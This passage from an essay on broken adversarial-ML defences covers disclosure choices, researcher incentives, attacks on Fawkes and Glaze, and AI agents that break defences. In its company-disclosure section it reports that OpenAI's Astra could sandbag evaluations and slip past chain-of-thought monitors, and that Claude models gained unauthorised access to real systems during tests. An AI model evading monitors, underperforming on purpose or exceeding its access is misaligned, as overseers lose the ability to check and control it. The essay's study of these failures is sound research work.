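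Carlini had made a different kind of mistake in 2018, when he worked with Athalye on a study of the ICLR defences. One of these, stochastic activation pruning, switches off parts of the network at random. Its designers had averaged the network's answers over many runs, but Carlini left this step out when he rebuilt the defence. His version then lost accuracy on ordinary pictures, so he changed another setting to restore the accuracy, which weakened the defence.

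More than two years later, *Erratum Concerning the Obfuscated Gradients Attack on Stochastic Activation Pruning* (Dhillon and Carlini, 2020) reported that the 2018 attack does not work on the correct version of the defence. Guneet Dhillon had helped design the defence, and Carlini was a critic of it. Even with more than 10,000 steps, the attack produced its chosen answer less than half the time. Yet pictures made to fool the undefended network fooled the defended one 70% of the time, which suggested that the gradient was masked. Dhillon and Carlini therefore computed the gradient on the undefended network while testing each picture on the defended one, and accuracy fell to 0.1%.

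In both cases the defence was much weaker than its designers had claimed, but for a while the published evidence for that was wrong. A designer may be right that an experiment reporting a break is flawed and still have a broken defence. In both cases a designer helped correct the critics' mistake, which is a good reason for critics to share their code and for designers to rerun it.

### Evidence that both sides can check

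Most of these disputes would have been shorter if the critics had saved their altered pictures and the designers had released the exact model behind each claim. Anyone with both can then check two conditions:

max |x′<sub>i</sub> − x<sub>i</sub>| ≤ ε, where the maximum runs over every pixel *i*, and *f*(x′) ≠ y

Two checks show whether an altered picture x′ defeats a defence. The first confirms that no pixel has changed by more than the threat model allows, and the second confirms that the model gets the picture wrong. Neither check uses the attack program, so bugs in that program can't affect the result. The first check would have exposed the error in the ensemble attack immediately. The second, run on the designers' own model, gives a correct result even if the critics developed their attack on a faulty copy.

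After their mistake, Zhang and colleagues began using one program to save the altered pictures and a separate one to test them against the original defence and data. Defences that use randomness need repeated tests, because the same picture may fool the model on one run and not the next. Zhang and colleagues ran each test ten times and reported the average.

Saved pictures are much less useful if the designers can say that their real model is different. That happened with logit pairing, with Sabre on CIFAR-10 and, to some extent, with the ensemble defence. Designers who release only the training code can make the same argument, because the critics may have trained the model badly.

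The code also has to stay unchanged. Designers can repair a defence, but the repaired version is a new defence and needs its own description and tests. The honeypot team's final paper described its amendments, so readers could see which version each result referred to. Sabre's code changed three times while its paper stayed the same, so it became unclear which version the published numbers applied to. A dated copy of the original code would have settled this, but it would not have shown whether the defence worked.

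Some disagreements are about the threat model. Fort argues that a change of 8 levels can sometimes alter what people see. When he showed a lecture audience two attacked pictures and a short list of possible answers, most people chose the same wrong answer as the model. Two pictures are little evidence, and Zhang and colleagues found that only some of their own successful changes had a recognisable meaning. Even if Fort is right, the defence's published figures were for changes of up to 8 levels, so his argument supports setting a different limit in future tests but doesn't justify discounting the break.

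Diallo and Patras similarly said that their threat model covered only attacks that use gradients. But anyone who can compute a model's gradient can also ignore it and try random changes to the input. A list of attack methods can't serve as a threat model, because real attackers won't keep to it.

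## Whether to publish a weakness, and what is owed to people who rely on the defence

Once a defence's authors and its critics agree that it fails, someone still has to decide how much to publish and when. The decision hardly matters for an abandoned prototype. But if a few companies have built the code into their products, as in the invented case, a detailed report may help strangers attack those products, and customers who aren't told about the weakness will keep relying on protection they don't have.

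### What attackers and defenders each gain

In *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*, Shevlane and Dafoe (2020) set out the factors that decide whether a publication helps attackers or defenders more. They were responding to a dispute over GPT-2, a text generator whose larger versions OpenAI had held back in February 2019 because people might use them to mass-produce fake reviews and news. That dispute is over, but the factors don't depend on a particular model.

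Publishing a weakness helps attackers only if they would not have learned about it otherwise. Capable attackers may find the flaw themselves and pass it on to others. Shevlane and Dafoe exclude the argument, sometimes made by researchers, that another team would soon publish the same result anyway. They want researchers to ask what decision they would like the whole field to make, since otherwise every team could justify publishing by pointing to the others. Attackers also have to be able to use what they read. They can use a working program with little effort, while a paper that only explains a principle may leave them with a lot of work.

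The same two questions apply to defenders. For them, it also matters how many more people will look for a solution once they know about the problem, whether a good solution exists, and how hard it is to get that solution to everyone who needs it.

The people who gain most from a published weakness are skilled enough to use it but not to discover it. Who they are depends on what the team releases. A new idea mostly helps experts, who can write the code themselves from the paper. Releasing the code makes more difference to people who couldn't have written it.

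Some invented numbers show how these factors combine. Suppose 10,000 organisations run a defence and five attackers have already found its flaw. A paper with working code would raise that to 50. If each attacker goes after every organisation that still relies on the defence, silence leads to 50,000 attacks. Publication leads to fewer than that only if

r > 1 − a<sub>0</sub> / a<sub>1</sub>

Here a<sub>0</sub> is the number of attackers who would know about the flaw anyway, a<sub>1</sub> is the number who know after publication, and r is the share of organisations that stop relying on the defence in time. With these numbers, more than 90% of the organisations would have to stop in time. If the team left out the code and the number of attackers who know rose only to ten, 50% would be enough.

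Real attacks are much less regular than this, and nobody knows the values in advance. But the formula helps explain why sensible people disagree. Someone who thinks most attackers already know about the flaw will expect publication to help even if few users respond, while someone who thinks most users will never hear about the flaw will expect publication to do harm.

### Why software security may be a poor guide

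Researchers who find a flaw in ordinary software usually publish it after warning the maker. Shevlane and Dafoe think this often makes sense. Programmers can usually write a patch within weeks, the patch removes the flaw completely, and many computers install it automatically, so r in the formula quickly gets close to 1. Attackers also have a good chance of finding software flaws on their own, so a<sub>0</sub> is already fairly high.

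Both sides of the GPT-2 dispute borrowed from this tradition. OpenAI called its staged release an experiment in "responsible disclosure", a term from software security. Two master's students at Brown University built and published their own version of GPT-2 to show that holding it back was pointless. One of them objected that software researchers often wait only about a month before publishing, while OpenAI was waiting several.

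The comparison fails when a weakness has no easy fix. In 2003, a researcher showed how someone with one ordinary key to a building could work out the master key. The only complete remedy was to replace the locks with a system that had no master key, and locksmiths accused him of being irresponsible. In another of Shevlane and Dafoe's examples, criminals used artificial speech to imitate a chief executive on the telephone. They exploited people's trust in a familiar voice, which no software update can change. Shevlane and Dafoe tentatively conclude that publishing AI research will do more harm than good to security in "a significant fraction of cases".

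That conclusion doesn't fully apply to broken defences. Their argument is mainly about people using AI against society, whereas the owner of a failed image classifier can switch it off. But that may be all the owner can do, because there may be no known defence that works. The framework also leaves out the scientific benefits of publication, such as keeping other researchers from building on a false result.

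A major advantage of switching a defence off, or no longer relying on it, is that users only need to know which promised protection failed and roughly how badly, not how the attack works.

### The case against silence

The formula assumes a fixed number of users, but more people may adopt the defence while a team says nothing. They may also take risks they would otherwise have avoided. For example, someone who trusts a filter to catch every malicious instruction may let a chatbot read their email and send replies. If the filter doesn't work, that person is worse off than someone who never had one.

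A defence can therefore do harm even if it stops some attacks. Suppose it blocks half of them, but its users expose themselves to three times as many because they believe it blocks nearly all. They then suffer one and a half times as many successful attacks as they would without it. Telling them the true figure could remove that excess even if the defence didn't improve.

The studies of image protection discussed below argue that this happens, but they don't measure how often. Also, if researchers stay silent, users don't learn about the flaw, while attackers can still find it themselves.

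### Coordinated disclosure and where it fits badly

Software researchers have a compromise called coordinated disclosure. The finder of a flaw privately tells the system's maintainers, and the two sides agree to delay publication until the maintainers have a fix that users can install. In the formula, the delay is meant to raise r before publication raises a<sub>1</sub>. During the delay, users are unknowingly exposed to anyone who already knows about the flaw.

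If a defence is a research prototype with no users, there is no patch to wait for, so a long delay protects nobody. Telling the authors is still worthwhile, as in the 2020 study of thirteen defences, because they can check the attack. But that takes a few weeks at most, and other researchers may be building on the false result in the meantime.

A team that reports a weakness in its own defence is both finder and maintainer, so it has to warn anyone who has built the defence into their own system. It often won't know who these users are, since anyone can copy public code without giving a name. The team can write to companies it has worked with and to the maintainers of software libraries that include its method, such as the IBM-led library that included Neural Cleanse. It can reach other users only through a public warning.

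The length of the delay is also harder to set. A software maker can usually estimate when a patch will be ready, but repairing a machine learning defence may be a research project with no guarantee of success. The proof-of-learning team published a repair that it called unproven, and Sabre's designers went through four versions of their code. A team that waits for a working repair might wait for ever, so it makes more sense to agree on a date. Before then, the people running the defence can at least switch it off or add another safeguard.

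### Image protection that an update cannot repair

Sometimes maintainers can repair a tool but not the things people have already made with it, as with Fawkes and Glaze. Each makes small changes to a picture before its owner posts it, so that a model trained on the picture learns the wrong thing. The attacker is whoever collects the pictures and trains the model. Fawkes is meant to stop face recognition systems from learning what someone looks like, and Glaze is meant to stop image generators from imitating an artist's style. Ben Zhao and Haitao Zheng's group at the University of Chicago developed both tools.

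Fawkes was released in July 2020 with a promise of "strong protection" against unauthorised face recognition, and people had downloaded it 500,000 times by April 2021. According to the University of Chicago's computer science department, Zhao expected others to find short-term ways around it but thought such tools would matter in the long run.

Radiya-Dixit, Hong and colleagues (2021), in *Data Poisoning Won't Save You From Facial Recognition*, argued that such tools fail in the long run. People have to choose the protection before they post a picture, but whoever copies the picture can keep it for years and then train any model on it, including kinds invented after it was posted. Faces change slowly, so old pictures stay useful. The protection therefore has to work against every future model, while those models only have to overcome protections that people have already used.

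They tested this on photographs of 530 celebrities. In each trial, one celebrity played a user who had protected every picture they posted, and the researchers measured how often a system failed to recognise that person in a new, unprotected photograph. The original Fawkes substantially raised the failure rate only for the model its designers had built it to fool. An update in April 2021 made the model it targeted fail every time and also worked against several other established models, but it didn't work against a model that had appeared the month before.

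The update also could not help people who had used the original version. When half of a person's pictures had the old protection and half had the new one, the failure rate of the model the update was built to fool fell from 100% to 6%. Even one unprotected picture among the protected ones greatly weakened the protection, and many people had posted unprotected pictures before Fawkes existed.

The experiments used tidy, correctly labelled photographs and one protected person at a time, which may have made recognition easier than in practice. Radiya-Dixit and colleagues also made recognition harder by counting only the system's first guess, although the police might be willing to look through 50 candidates. The argument about timing doesn't depend on these details.

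Radiya-Dixit and colleagues published their code. The likely attackers are companies that already employ face recognition specialists, so they probably learned little from it that they couldn't have worked out themselves. Users of Fawkes had more to learn. The researchers worried that some people had put their photographs online only because of Fawkes, and now had less privacy than before.

The Glaze team faced the same problem with a different kind of attacker. Someone who wants to copy an artist's style may have little technical skill, so published instructions could matter more. The first outside attack, IMPRESS, appeared in 2023. In *A Response to Glaze Purification via IMPRESS*, the Glaze team (Shan, Wu and colleagues, 2023) replied that they had tested the attackers' code and found several limitations in the attack. One was that it did poorly on contemporary artists, whose work the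 image generator had barely learned.

That objection did not hold for long. Hönig, Rando and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Perturbations Cannot Reliably Protect Artists From Generative AI*, tested Glaze and two similar tools, Mist and Anti-DreamBooth, on the work of five historical and five contemporary artists. For each artist, they trained a generator on 18 protected pictures and asked it for 10 new images. Five people then compared each image with one from a generator trained on unprotected pictures, judging both its quality and its style. The success rate was the share of comparisons in which people preferred the image from the protected pictures:

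success rate = (number of judgements preferring that image) / (10 × 5)

A rate of 50% means that the protection made no difference, and a rate near zero means that it worked very well.

The researchers calculated that Glaze's original evaluation implied a rate of at most 10%, but they measured 30% before trying to get around the protection. With their best single method, the median rate was above 40% for all three tools, and the method worked about as well for contemporary artists (43.5%) as for historical ones (42.2%). Contrary to what was promised, artists could not post protected work and expect a forger to get much worse results from it.

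Paid online workers made the comparisons because most of the artists the researchers approached were reluctant to take part in a study of the tools' limitations. Artists might notice differences that other people miss, although customers are often not artists.

Hönig and colleagues used only techniques that predated the protection tools, and they infer that even unskilled forgers could have bypassed the protection from the start. If so, publication helped artists much more than it helped forgers. But a forger could have had all the techniques without thinking to combine them, and nobody has counted how many thought of it. Publishing the method probably helped some forgers, though perhaps not many.

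They told the makers of the affected tools before publishing, as the IMPRESS team had also told Glaze's makers. The Glaze team thanked the researchers for the warning and confirmed that the attack had a significant effect on version 1 and some effect on version 2.0. It also announced version 2.1, which was more resistant. The team had first tested its own reconstruction of the attack. After the researchers shared their code, it added a note that this code produced better images than its reconstruction. Private sharing therefore gave the makers a more accurate test and still allowed the researchers to publish.

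Version 2.1 helps only with pictures that an artist processes and posts after its release, so it couldn't protect those already in circulation. An artist can replace the old file on their own website, but not the copies that other people have downloaded or that an internet archive has kept.

The Glaze team draws a different conclusion. It says the paper's message is that nobody should release protection that might one day fail, and it compares Glaze to virus scanners and spam filters, which are useful even though attackers sometimes get past them. It adds that most artists understand they will need to keep updating Glaze.

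The team is right that imperfect protection can be worth having, and the paper's warning that such tools aren't reliable is narrower than the message the team attributes to it. But the comparison with virus scanners is weak on the most important point, because an updated scanner protects the same computer as before, whereas a Glaze update does nothing for a picture that a forger already has. It is unclear whether artists understand this, since neither side surveyed them about it. Artists who do understand may still reasonably choose Glaze for work they would have posted anyway.

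A year later, *LightShed* (Foerster, Behrouzi and colleagues, 2025) reported a further attack on Glaze and on NightShade, a related tool meant to corrupt models that train on artists' work. The system detected 99.98% of pictures protected with NightShade, flagged no clean ones, and could remove the protection. Together the two tools had over 8.8 million downloads, according to the project's website. The University of Cambridge reported that the researchers hoped publicity would alert artists to the problem.

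The LightShed researchers were more careful with their code than Radiya-Dixit and colleagues had been. Their website offers it only for research and by email request. But artists who rely on Glaze's website may not hear of LightShed. In July 2026, the Glaze team's list of known attacks still included only IMPRESS and the 2024 attack.

### Companies that report on safeguards in use

A company that runs its own models can change a safeguard for all its users at once, so it doesn't have Glaze's problem with old copies. But outsiders usually can't inspect the safeguard, and they depend on the company to tell them when it gets weaker. OpenAI and Anthropic published such admissions within a few days of each other in 2026.

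OpenAI disclosed a weakness in a safeguard for GPT-6 Astra, which it released on 3 September. The safeguard is a monitor that reads the chain of thought, the text a model writes while working through a problem, for signs that the model intends to misbehave. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) states that Astra is harder to monitor this way than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra has more control over what it writes in its chain of thought and is less likely to include anything incriminating. When testers told it to evade monitoring, it could deliberately do badly in an evaluation without the monitors noticing. It could also sometimes get past OpenAI's internal monitors on sabotage tasks.

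OpenAI published this on the day of the launch, before customers had begun to rely on the model. The overview refers readers to a longer system card instead of giving the size of the drop, and it doesn't mention Astra's architecture. Fortune (2026) reported that several AI safety experts were alarmed by Astra's use of looped Transformers, a design in which data passes through the same layers several times, so a model can do more work before it writes anything. They worried less about Astra than about other companies adopting the technique and taking it further. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, urged OpenAI to lead work on an industry standard for monitoring.

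The overview also reports, reassuringly, that Astra received about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as Sol in a simulation based on more than 54,000 internal coding tasks. It doesn't explain what produced the flags. If a monitor raised them after reading the chain of thought, Astra might have received fewer partly because its chain of thought reveals less. OpenAI concludes that it needs ways to check a model's behaviour without relying on the chain of thought.

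Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), posted on 31 August, is about safeguards that had failed. A month earlier, the company had reported three incidents in which its Claude models gained unauthorised access to real computer systems during security tests. An outside evaluator's test environment had an internet connection that should have been closed. Anthropic blames both poor operational security and the models. It says the models were willing to cause harm to complete a narrow task and may have explained away evidence that the systems were real.

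It admits that it had largely relied on a single layer of protection and generally reviewed only a sample of evaluation records afterwards. It also reports that some earlier training runs had accidentally trained models on their chain of thought, which may teach a model to hide its reasoning, and that human reviewers had dismissed some correct warnings about faulty training tasks.

The post describes the repairs in more detail than the failures. It says only that "a fraction" of runs had the chain-of-thought problem, and it doesn't say whose systems the models entered. Anthropic calls its account of the causes preliminary and says it is planning an independent review with METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models. In a later assessment of the incidents, Anthropic said that its pre-release checks had not warned it of misalignment this severe.

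Some weaknesses can no longer help an attacker by the time a company discloses them. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* describes a gap that Anthropic disclosed in August 2026. Filters meant to stop its models from helping anyone build a biological weapon had not run on these chats from May 2025 to April 2026. The gap had been closed for months when Anthropic reported it, but people who had assumed that the filters covered all use learned that they had been wrong.

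These admissions can also help other defenders. Anthropic says that OpenAI's disclosure of a similar failure prompted its own investigation in July. According to a follow-up letter to Anthropic from the Office of Rep. Casar, a member of the US Congress, the earliest incident took place in April, and Anthropic began reviewing its records on 23 July, two days after OpenAI's disclosure. The letter criticises Anthropic because nothing in its answers suggested that its own systems would ever have caught the incidents. The episode is also good evidence for publication, since one company's report led another to find failures it had missed for about three months. A general description may be enough for this purpose, because the second company can search its own records.

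### Legal duties

Whether the law requires a report depends mainly on whether a commercial product or a powerful model is involved, and on whether an incident or attack has occurred. The EU's Cyber Resilience Act of 2024 covers digital products that companies supply commercially in the EU. As originally adopted, it requires manufacturers, from 11 September 2026, to report severe security incidents and any vulnerability that attackers are actively exploiting.

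An attack that exists only in its authors' laboratory does not meet that description. The Act also generally doesn't cover code that a university gives away outside any commercial activity. A company that builds the same code into a product can't rely on this exemption, so it might have to report a flaw even when the original authors don't have to.

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act of 2025 requires developers of the most powerful models to report "critical safety incidents" to the state. As originally written, the law includes cases where a model deceives its developer to get around monitoring and so materially increases the risk of a catastrophe, but it excludes deception in a test designed to provoke it. OpenAI's findings about Astra came largely from such tests, so the findings alone would probably not count.

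Amendments, official guidance and court rulings can change how both laws apply, so a team with a commercial product needs to check the current position. Neither law requires anyone to correct a research paper. In most cases, then, researchers who publish an academic defence will have to decide for themselves whether to publish a weakness in it, subject to any conference ethics rules.

### How much to publish, and when

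Full publication gives everyone the failed claim, the evidence and the working attack at the same time. This suits a prototype that nobody uses, or a flaw so easy to find that hiding it achieves little. Other researchers can also rerun the attack and catch errors like the one in the first attack on the ensemble defence.

Delaying publication is justified only if somebody will use the time. A company might need a month to replace a filter, for example. A delay cannot help with pictures that people protected with Fawkes and posted years ago, and while it lasts, more people will post pictures that they might otherwise have kept private. A team can also warn users immediately and release the attack after users have had time to respond.

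Researchers can publish a summary without working code that identifies which version of the defence failed, which claim about it was wrong and by how much. In the invented case, the team could announce that robust accuracy is at most 10% instead of 60% under the original threat model. Users can act on that information. It also helps attackers by showing them that a working attack exists, but they still have to find it. How long this delays them depends on the flaw, and Shevlane and Dafoe warn that when a paper is published without code, other people often write it.

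The main drawback of a summary is that readers have to trust it, including any reassurance that comes with the admission. Releasing a set of altered pictures would let them check the break, but a skilled reader might also learn something about the attack from them. The team could also share its code only with researchers who ask for it, as LightShed does, but the team would then have to decide who counts as a researcher.

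## What researchers gain and lose by reporting

Reporting a weakness can protect users and save other researchers time, but most of the drawbacks fall on the team that reports it. A team's expected gains and losses probably affect how often it reports weaknesses.

A small model with invented numbers illustrates the choice. Suppose a team has found a weakness in its own published defence and nobody else knows about it. Reporting it costs the team *a*, in time and in damage to its reputation, and brings a benefit *b*, such as a follow-up paper. If the team stays silent, there is a probability *p* that outsiders will find the weakness anyway, which would cost the team *L*. On average silence costs *p* times *L*, so the team does better by reporting when

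p × L > a − b

Suppose *a* is 3 months of work, *b* is 1 and *L* is 5. Reporting then loses a team 2 months on balance, and it is the better choice when *p*, the chance of discovery, is above 2/5, or 40%. A team that puts that chance at 30% expects to lose 1.5 months by staying silent and 2 by reporting, so it has a selfish reason to stay silent. At 50%, it expects to lose 2.5 months by staying silent, so reporting is better.

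The value of *p* depends on how many years ahead the team looks. If outsiders have a constant chance *h* of finding the weakness each year, then over *n* years *p* is 1 − (1 − *h*)<sup>*n*</sup>. It passes the threshold of 0.4 after five years if *h* is 10%, and after three if *h* is 20%. Someone who expects to leave research in two years may therefore see no reason to report.

*a* and *L* also overlap, because the original paper loses standing whoever reports the failure. If this accounts for 2 months of each, the other month in *a* is the work of preparing the report, and the other 3 months in *L* are the extra damage from having outsiders find the failure. Without that extra damage, *L* would be only 2 and the threshold would rise to 1, so reporting would never leave the researcher better off. The selfish case for reporting therefore depends heavily on whether other scientists think worse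 of people who didn't report their own mistakes.

### Citations after a retraction

The most detailed evidence on this comes from retractions, in which a journal withdraws a published paper. In *The Retraction Penalty*, Lu, Jin and colleagues (2013) used the Web of Science, a large index of scientific papers, to study how a retraction affects citations to the same researchers' earlier work. They took 667 retracted papers by authors with only one retraction each and traced about 45,000 earlier papers by those authors. They compared earlier papers with others from the same field and year that had almost the same number of citations up to the retraction. If a paper received fewer citations than its matches afterwards, the retraction was the likely cause.

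When the authors had not reported the error themselves, their earlier papers each received on average 6.9% fewer citations a year than the papers they were matched with. The gap was 4.7% in the first two years and 12.5% after five years or more. The average author had 26 earlier papers, so these losses added up to about 2.4 citations a year, almost as many as the 2.9 that the retracted paper lost.

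When the authors had reported the error to the journal, as in 21.9% of all retractions, their earlier papers showed no statistically significant loss of citations. Five or more years later, the retracted paper's own citations were down 86.2% if the authors had reported the error and 81.5% if they hadn't. At face value, these results mean that the extra damage in *L* is real and that authors can avoid it by reporting first.

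But authors who report their own errors are not a random sample. Suppose an author loses no citations for a harmless slip and 10% for a serious error, whoever reports it. If 90 out of 100 self-reported errors are slips, the average loss is 1%. If only 30 out of 100 other errors are slips, the average loss is 7%. Self-reporting would look very valuable, although it makes no difference in this example. Lu and colleagues acknowledge that self-reported errors may be less harmful or easier to explain.

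The kind of error seems to matter. In *The Career Effects of Scandal*, Azoulay, Bonatti and Krieger (2015) compared 376 American medical researchers who had a paper retracted with 759 who hadn't. They counted only citations to earlier work in other research areas, so a general loss of interest in the retracted paper's topic could not explain a drop. Citations fell by 10% on average and by almost 20% in clear cases of misconduct. If people guilty of misconduct rarely report themselves, that alone could explain much of the difference that Lu and colleagues found.

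Co-authors don't share the loss equally. Jin, Jones and colleagues (2013), in *The Reverse Matthew Effect*, studied 276 retracted team papers whose errors the authors had not reported. Eminent authors lost few or no citations to their earlier work, while less eminent ones lost a substantial share, especially if they had an eminent co-author. Readers seem to assume that the eminent author was not to blame. One comparison defined eminent authors as the top tenth of the sample by h-index, which combines the number of papers with citations. In that comparison, among authors with an eminent co-author, the less eminent fared about 15% worse than the eminent.

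This complicates the model, because *L* differs among members of a team. A senior researcher may have the most influence over whether to report and also the least to fear from discovery. The study left out self-reported errors, so it doesn't show whether an eminent co-author would also avoid the harm of reporting.

### Why a broken defence is not a retraction

These studies predate 2025, and nearly half of the retractions that Lu and colleagues counted were in biology and medicine. They also concern retracted papers, and many readers associate retraction with fraud. A paper whose defence has been broken usually stays in print and may gain citations, because later researchers use the defence as an example or a target.

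A failed defence is probably more like a failed replication, in which other scientists repeat an experiment and don't get the same result, than a retraction. According to *Self-correction in science* (2022), retraction cuts a paper's citations by more than half, while failure to replicate has a much weaker effect, if any. Estimates of *a* and *L* from retraction studies are therefore probably too high for a team whose defence fails.

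Azoulay and his co-authors also offer a simple model of how readers change their minds, which helps to explain the difference. In slightly simplified notation, let *g* be the readers' initial belief that a researcher does good work, expressed as a probability. Let *m* be how many times more often a bad event happens to poor researchers than to good ones. After the event, the readers' belief becomes

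g / ( g + (1 − g) × m )

Suppose a reader believes with probability *g* = 0.8 that a researcher is good, and let *m* be how many times as likely an event is for a poor researcher as for a good one. If the event is fraud and *m* is 6, the reader's belief falls to 0.4. If the event is almost as common among good researchers as among poor ones and *m* is 1.2, it falls only to 0.77.

A break by outsiders usually resembles the second case. The attackers in the 2020 study substantially weakened all thirteen defences, so readers can't infer much about any one team. They would learn much more from evidence that the team had known about the weakness for two years and said nothing. But outsiders who find a weakness usually can't tell whether the team already knew, unless a former member talks or somebody releases old records. A team that keeps quiet may therefore expect *L* to be small even if outsiders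 are likely to find the weakness, which makes the selfish case for reporting weaker than the retraction studies suggest.

Some of the damage falls on other people's work. In *Retractions*, Azoulay, Furman and colleagues (2014) examined over 1,100 retractions and found that citations to earlier papers on closely related topics also fell by 5 to 10%, and by more when fraud was involved. A team with several papers on one kind of defence might worry that admitting one failure will make readers doubt the whole approach, and that doubt would sometimes be justified.

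### Why researchers stay silent

Psychologists have asked scientists about doubts they never made public. In 2016, Dana Carney announced that she no longer believed that adopting a powerful posture changes how people feel and behave, a well-known effect she had helped to report. Her statement led Rohrer, Tierney and colleagues to start the Loss-of-Confidence Project, which they describe in *Putting the Self in Self-Correction* (2021). They invited psychologists to write about a published finding of their own that they no longer trusted. The finding had to be the main result of the paper, and the writer had to accept responsibility for the error.

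The project's website had about 4,700 page views and the public response was very favourable, but the project received only thirteen statements. Seven described selective analysis, such as trying several analyses and reporting the one that worked best. Julia Strand had found a bug in her experiment's program. The experiment measured how quickly people responded with and without a moving circle on the screen, and the program accidentally added a delay whenever the circle was absent. She discovered this while trying to extend the work, as a team might find a flaw in its old attack code while building a new defence.

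Richard Lucas's team excluded some participants who seemed to have misunderstood the instructions. He still found that explanation compelling, but admitted that the team would never have looked for misunderstandings if the results had come out as it wanted. Designers who attack their own defence are in much the same position when the attack fails, because they have the result they wanted and less reason to check the attack for mistakes.

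Rohrer and colleagues also ran an anonymous survey, which 316 scientists completed. Of these, 44% had lost confidence in at least one of their findings, and another 14% weren't sure whether they had. About 12% of all respondents had lost confidence because of mistakes they took primary responsibility for, so they might have qualified to write a statement. The loss of confidence was on public record in only 17% of the reported cases, mostly in places with no direct link to the original paper, such as a later publication or a conference talk.

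The scientists who had kept quiet could give several reasons:

| Reason for not going public | Share |
|---|---|
| Not sure enough about the problem | 68% |
| The finding had not attracted much attention | 46% |
| Worry about hurting co-authors' feelings | 33% |
| No suitable place to publish it | 25% |
| Unsure how best to communicate it | 25% |
| Worry about how others would see it | 24% |

Fear for one's reputation was the least common reason, although people may be reluctant to admit to it even anonymously. The most common reason should matter less in machine learning, because a working attack settles most doubts about whether a defence fails. A psychologist may need a large new experiment to find out whether an old result was wrong, whereas a designer can often count the images that the defended model misclassifies under a new attack. But designers who only suspect a weakness must first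 build the attack, and some may prefer not to so that they can honestly say they aren't sure.

The second reason fits the model, because outsiders are less likely to test a defence that nobody noticed, and silence about its weaknesses does less harm. We can't estimate from the survey how common any of this is in science, let alone in machine learning. Rohrer and colleagues recruited respondents through social media and mailing lists, many of them for psychologists, and people with doubts about their own work may have been more likely to respond.

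### How colleagues judge an admission

Experiments suggest that scientists expect to be judged more harshly than they would be. In *The Reputational Consequences of Failed Replications and Wrongness Admission among Scientists*, Fetterman and Sassenberg (2015) asked 281 published scientists to imagine that another laboratory had twice failed to replicate a finding and blogged about it. Half imagined the finding was their own, and half imagined it was someone else's. In some versions, the original scientist then posted that they seemed to have been wrong, and in others that they still believed in the effect.

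The participants answered 15 questions about the scientist's reputation on a scale from 1 to 5, with higher scores meaning more damage. Those who imagined their own finding expected an average score of 2.87, while those who imagined someone else's gave 2.24. In the second group, the average was 2.09 for a scientist who admitted the error and 2.38 for one who didn't. The admission mainly improved opinions of how the scientist had done the original study, and made no clear difference to whether people would want to work with the scientist.

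The participants also seemed to misjudge how an admission would affect suspicion of their other work. They expected an admission to increase suspicion slightly, but in judgements of other people it slightly reduced suspicion. Neither difference was statistically significant on its own, though the contrast between them was.

The situations were hypothetical, and many participants came through Twitter, where scientists may have been unusually keen on replication. Participants may also have said what they thought people ought to think.

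The bigger problem for a team with an undiscovered weakness is that outsiders had already published the failure in every version of the story. The experiment therefore shows how to respond after discovery, but gives little evidence about what a team loses by reporting first. It may even give a calculating team a reason to wait. If conceding gracefully after outsiders break the defence reduces *L* from 5 to 4, the threshold for reporting first rises from 0.4 to 0.5.

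People outside science may be less forgiving. *The Reproducibility Movement in Psychology* (2022) reports experiments in which students and other members of the public judged a researcher whose single study had failed to replicate to be less competent, less likeable and less honest. They also doubted the researcher's other work and were less willing to seek their advice. A designer who sells a defence depends on people outside science as well as on colleagues who know how often defences fail.

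### Whether rewards for attacks help

Researchers in AI security publish more attacks than defences. If conferences reward attacks, a team might be able to publish a new paper on the failure of its own defence, which would raise *b*.

In a 2026 attempt to measure this imbalance, Zhang took the papers cited in 16 reviews of AI security and classified them by hand according to their main contribution. After removing duplicates, he counted 644 attack papers and 518 defence papers, or 1.24 attacks for every defence. The ratio was 2.10 to 1 at security conferences and 1.12 to 1 at AI conferences, though AI conferences varied widely. Defences outnumbered attacks at NeurIPS (0.82 to 1), while CVPR, a leading computer vision conference, had more than four attacks for every defence.

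These ratios of attacks to defences depend a lot on which reviews are included, and a different selection could easily have produced a ratio below 1. One review of black-box attacks cites 172 attack papers and five defence papers, while one on mathematically proven robustness cites 19 attacks and 162 defences. Before removing duplicates, the 16 reviews cite 787 attacks and 563 defences, a ratio of 1.40 to 1. Leaving out only the review of black-box attacks lowers this to 1.10, and leaving out only the one on proven robustness raises it to 1.92.

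Some of the labels are also debatable. Zhang counts tools like Fawkes as attacks because they defeat face recognition systems, but people who use these tools would call them defences.

A count of published papers also doesn't show how well conferences reward each kind, since researchers may simply submit more attack papers. Zhang gives plausible reasons why attacks are easier to publish, for example that researchers have less to prove. But he acknowledges that the citations in reviews don't directly measure everything the field produces.

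Conferences may favour attacks, but Carlini, Rando and colleagues (2025) write in *AutoAdvExBench* that academics typically don't regard breaking a single defence as a research contribution. Published attack papers tend to identify a new kind of failure that affects eight, ten or thirteen defences. A team whose new attack works only on its own old method may therefore have little to publish, even if the result would be useful to people who rely on that method.

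The reward is greatest when the weakness leads to something more general. The Chicago group's latent backdoors were a new kind of attack that mattered well beyond Neural Cleanse. In the Loss-of-Confidence Project, Raphael Silberzahn and Eric Uhlmann described how another researcher had overturned their finding that Germans with noble-sounding names were more often managers. They published the new result with him, and the experience inspired them to study what happens when many teams analyse the same data, so for them *b* included a new line of research.

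Rewards for attacks also encourage outsiders to publish breaks. The designers might know the code better, but outsiders have no earlier claim to withdraw. The rewards therefore probably do more to raise the chance that an outsider publishes a break than to make teams attack their own work, although that higher chance is itself a reason for a team to report first.

The value of a second paper could also tempt a team to hold back a weakness it finds before publication, so that it gets credit for both the defence and the attack. None of the cases described here shows that anyone did this, and it would be hard to prove.

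### AI systems that look for weaknesses

Until recently, a defence failed publicly only if someone with the right skills took an interest in it. Language models can now do some of the work of breaking defences, and Carlini, Rando and colleagues built their benchmark to measure how much.

The researchers began with more than 600,000 papers and narrowed them down to 211 distinct defences against altered images with public code. They could not get most of these running within a few hours, usually because the code needed outdated software or lacked instructions. That left 51 working implementations from 46 papers, to which they added 24 simplified defences from a self-study course, for a total of 75.

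For each defence, an AI agent received the code and 1,000 images, and had to alter the images within a fixed limit so that the model misclassified them. An attack succeeded if it reduced the defence's accuracy to less than half its ordinary level. The agent first got the defence to run, then made it possible to compute a gradient, then tried a one-step attack, and finally extended the attack to many steps.

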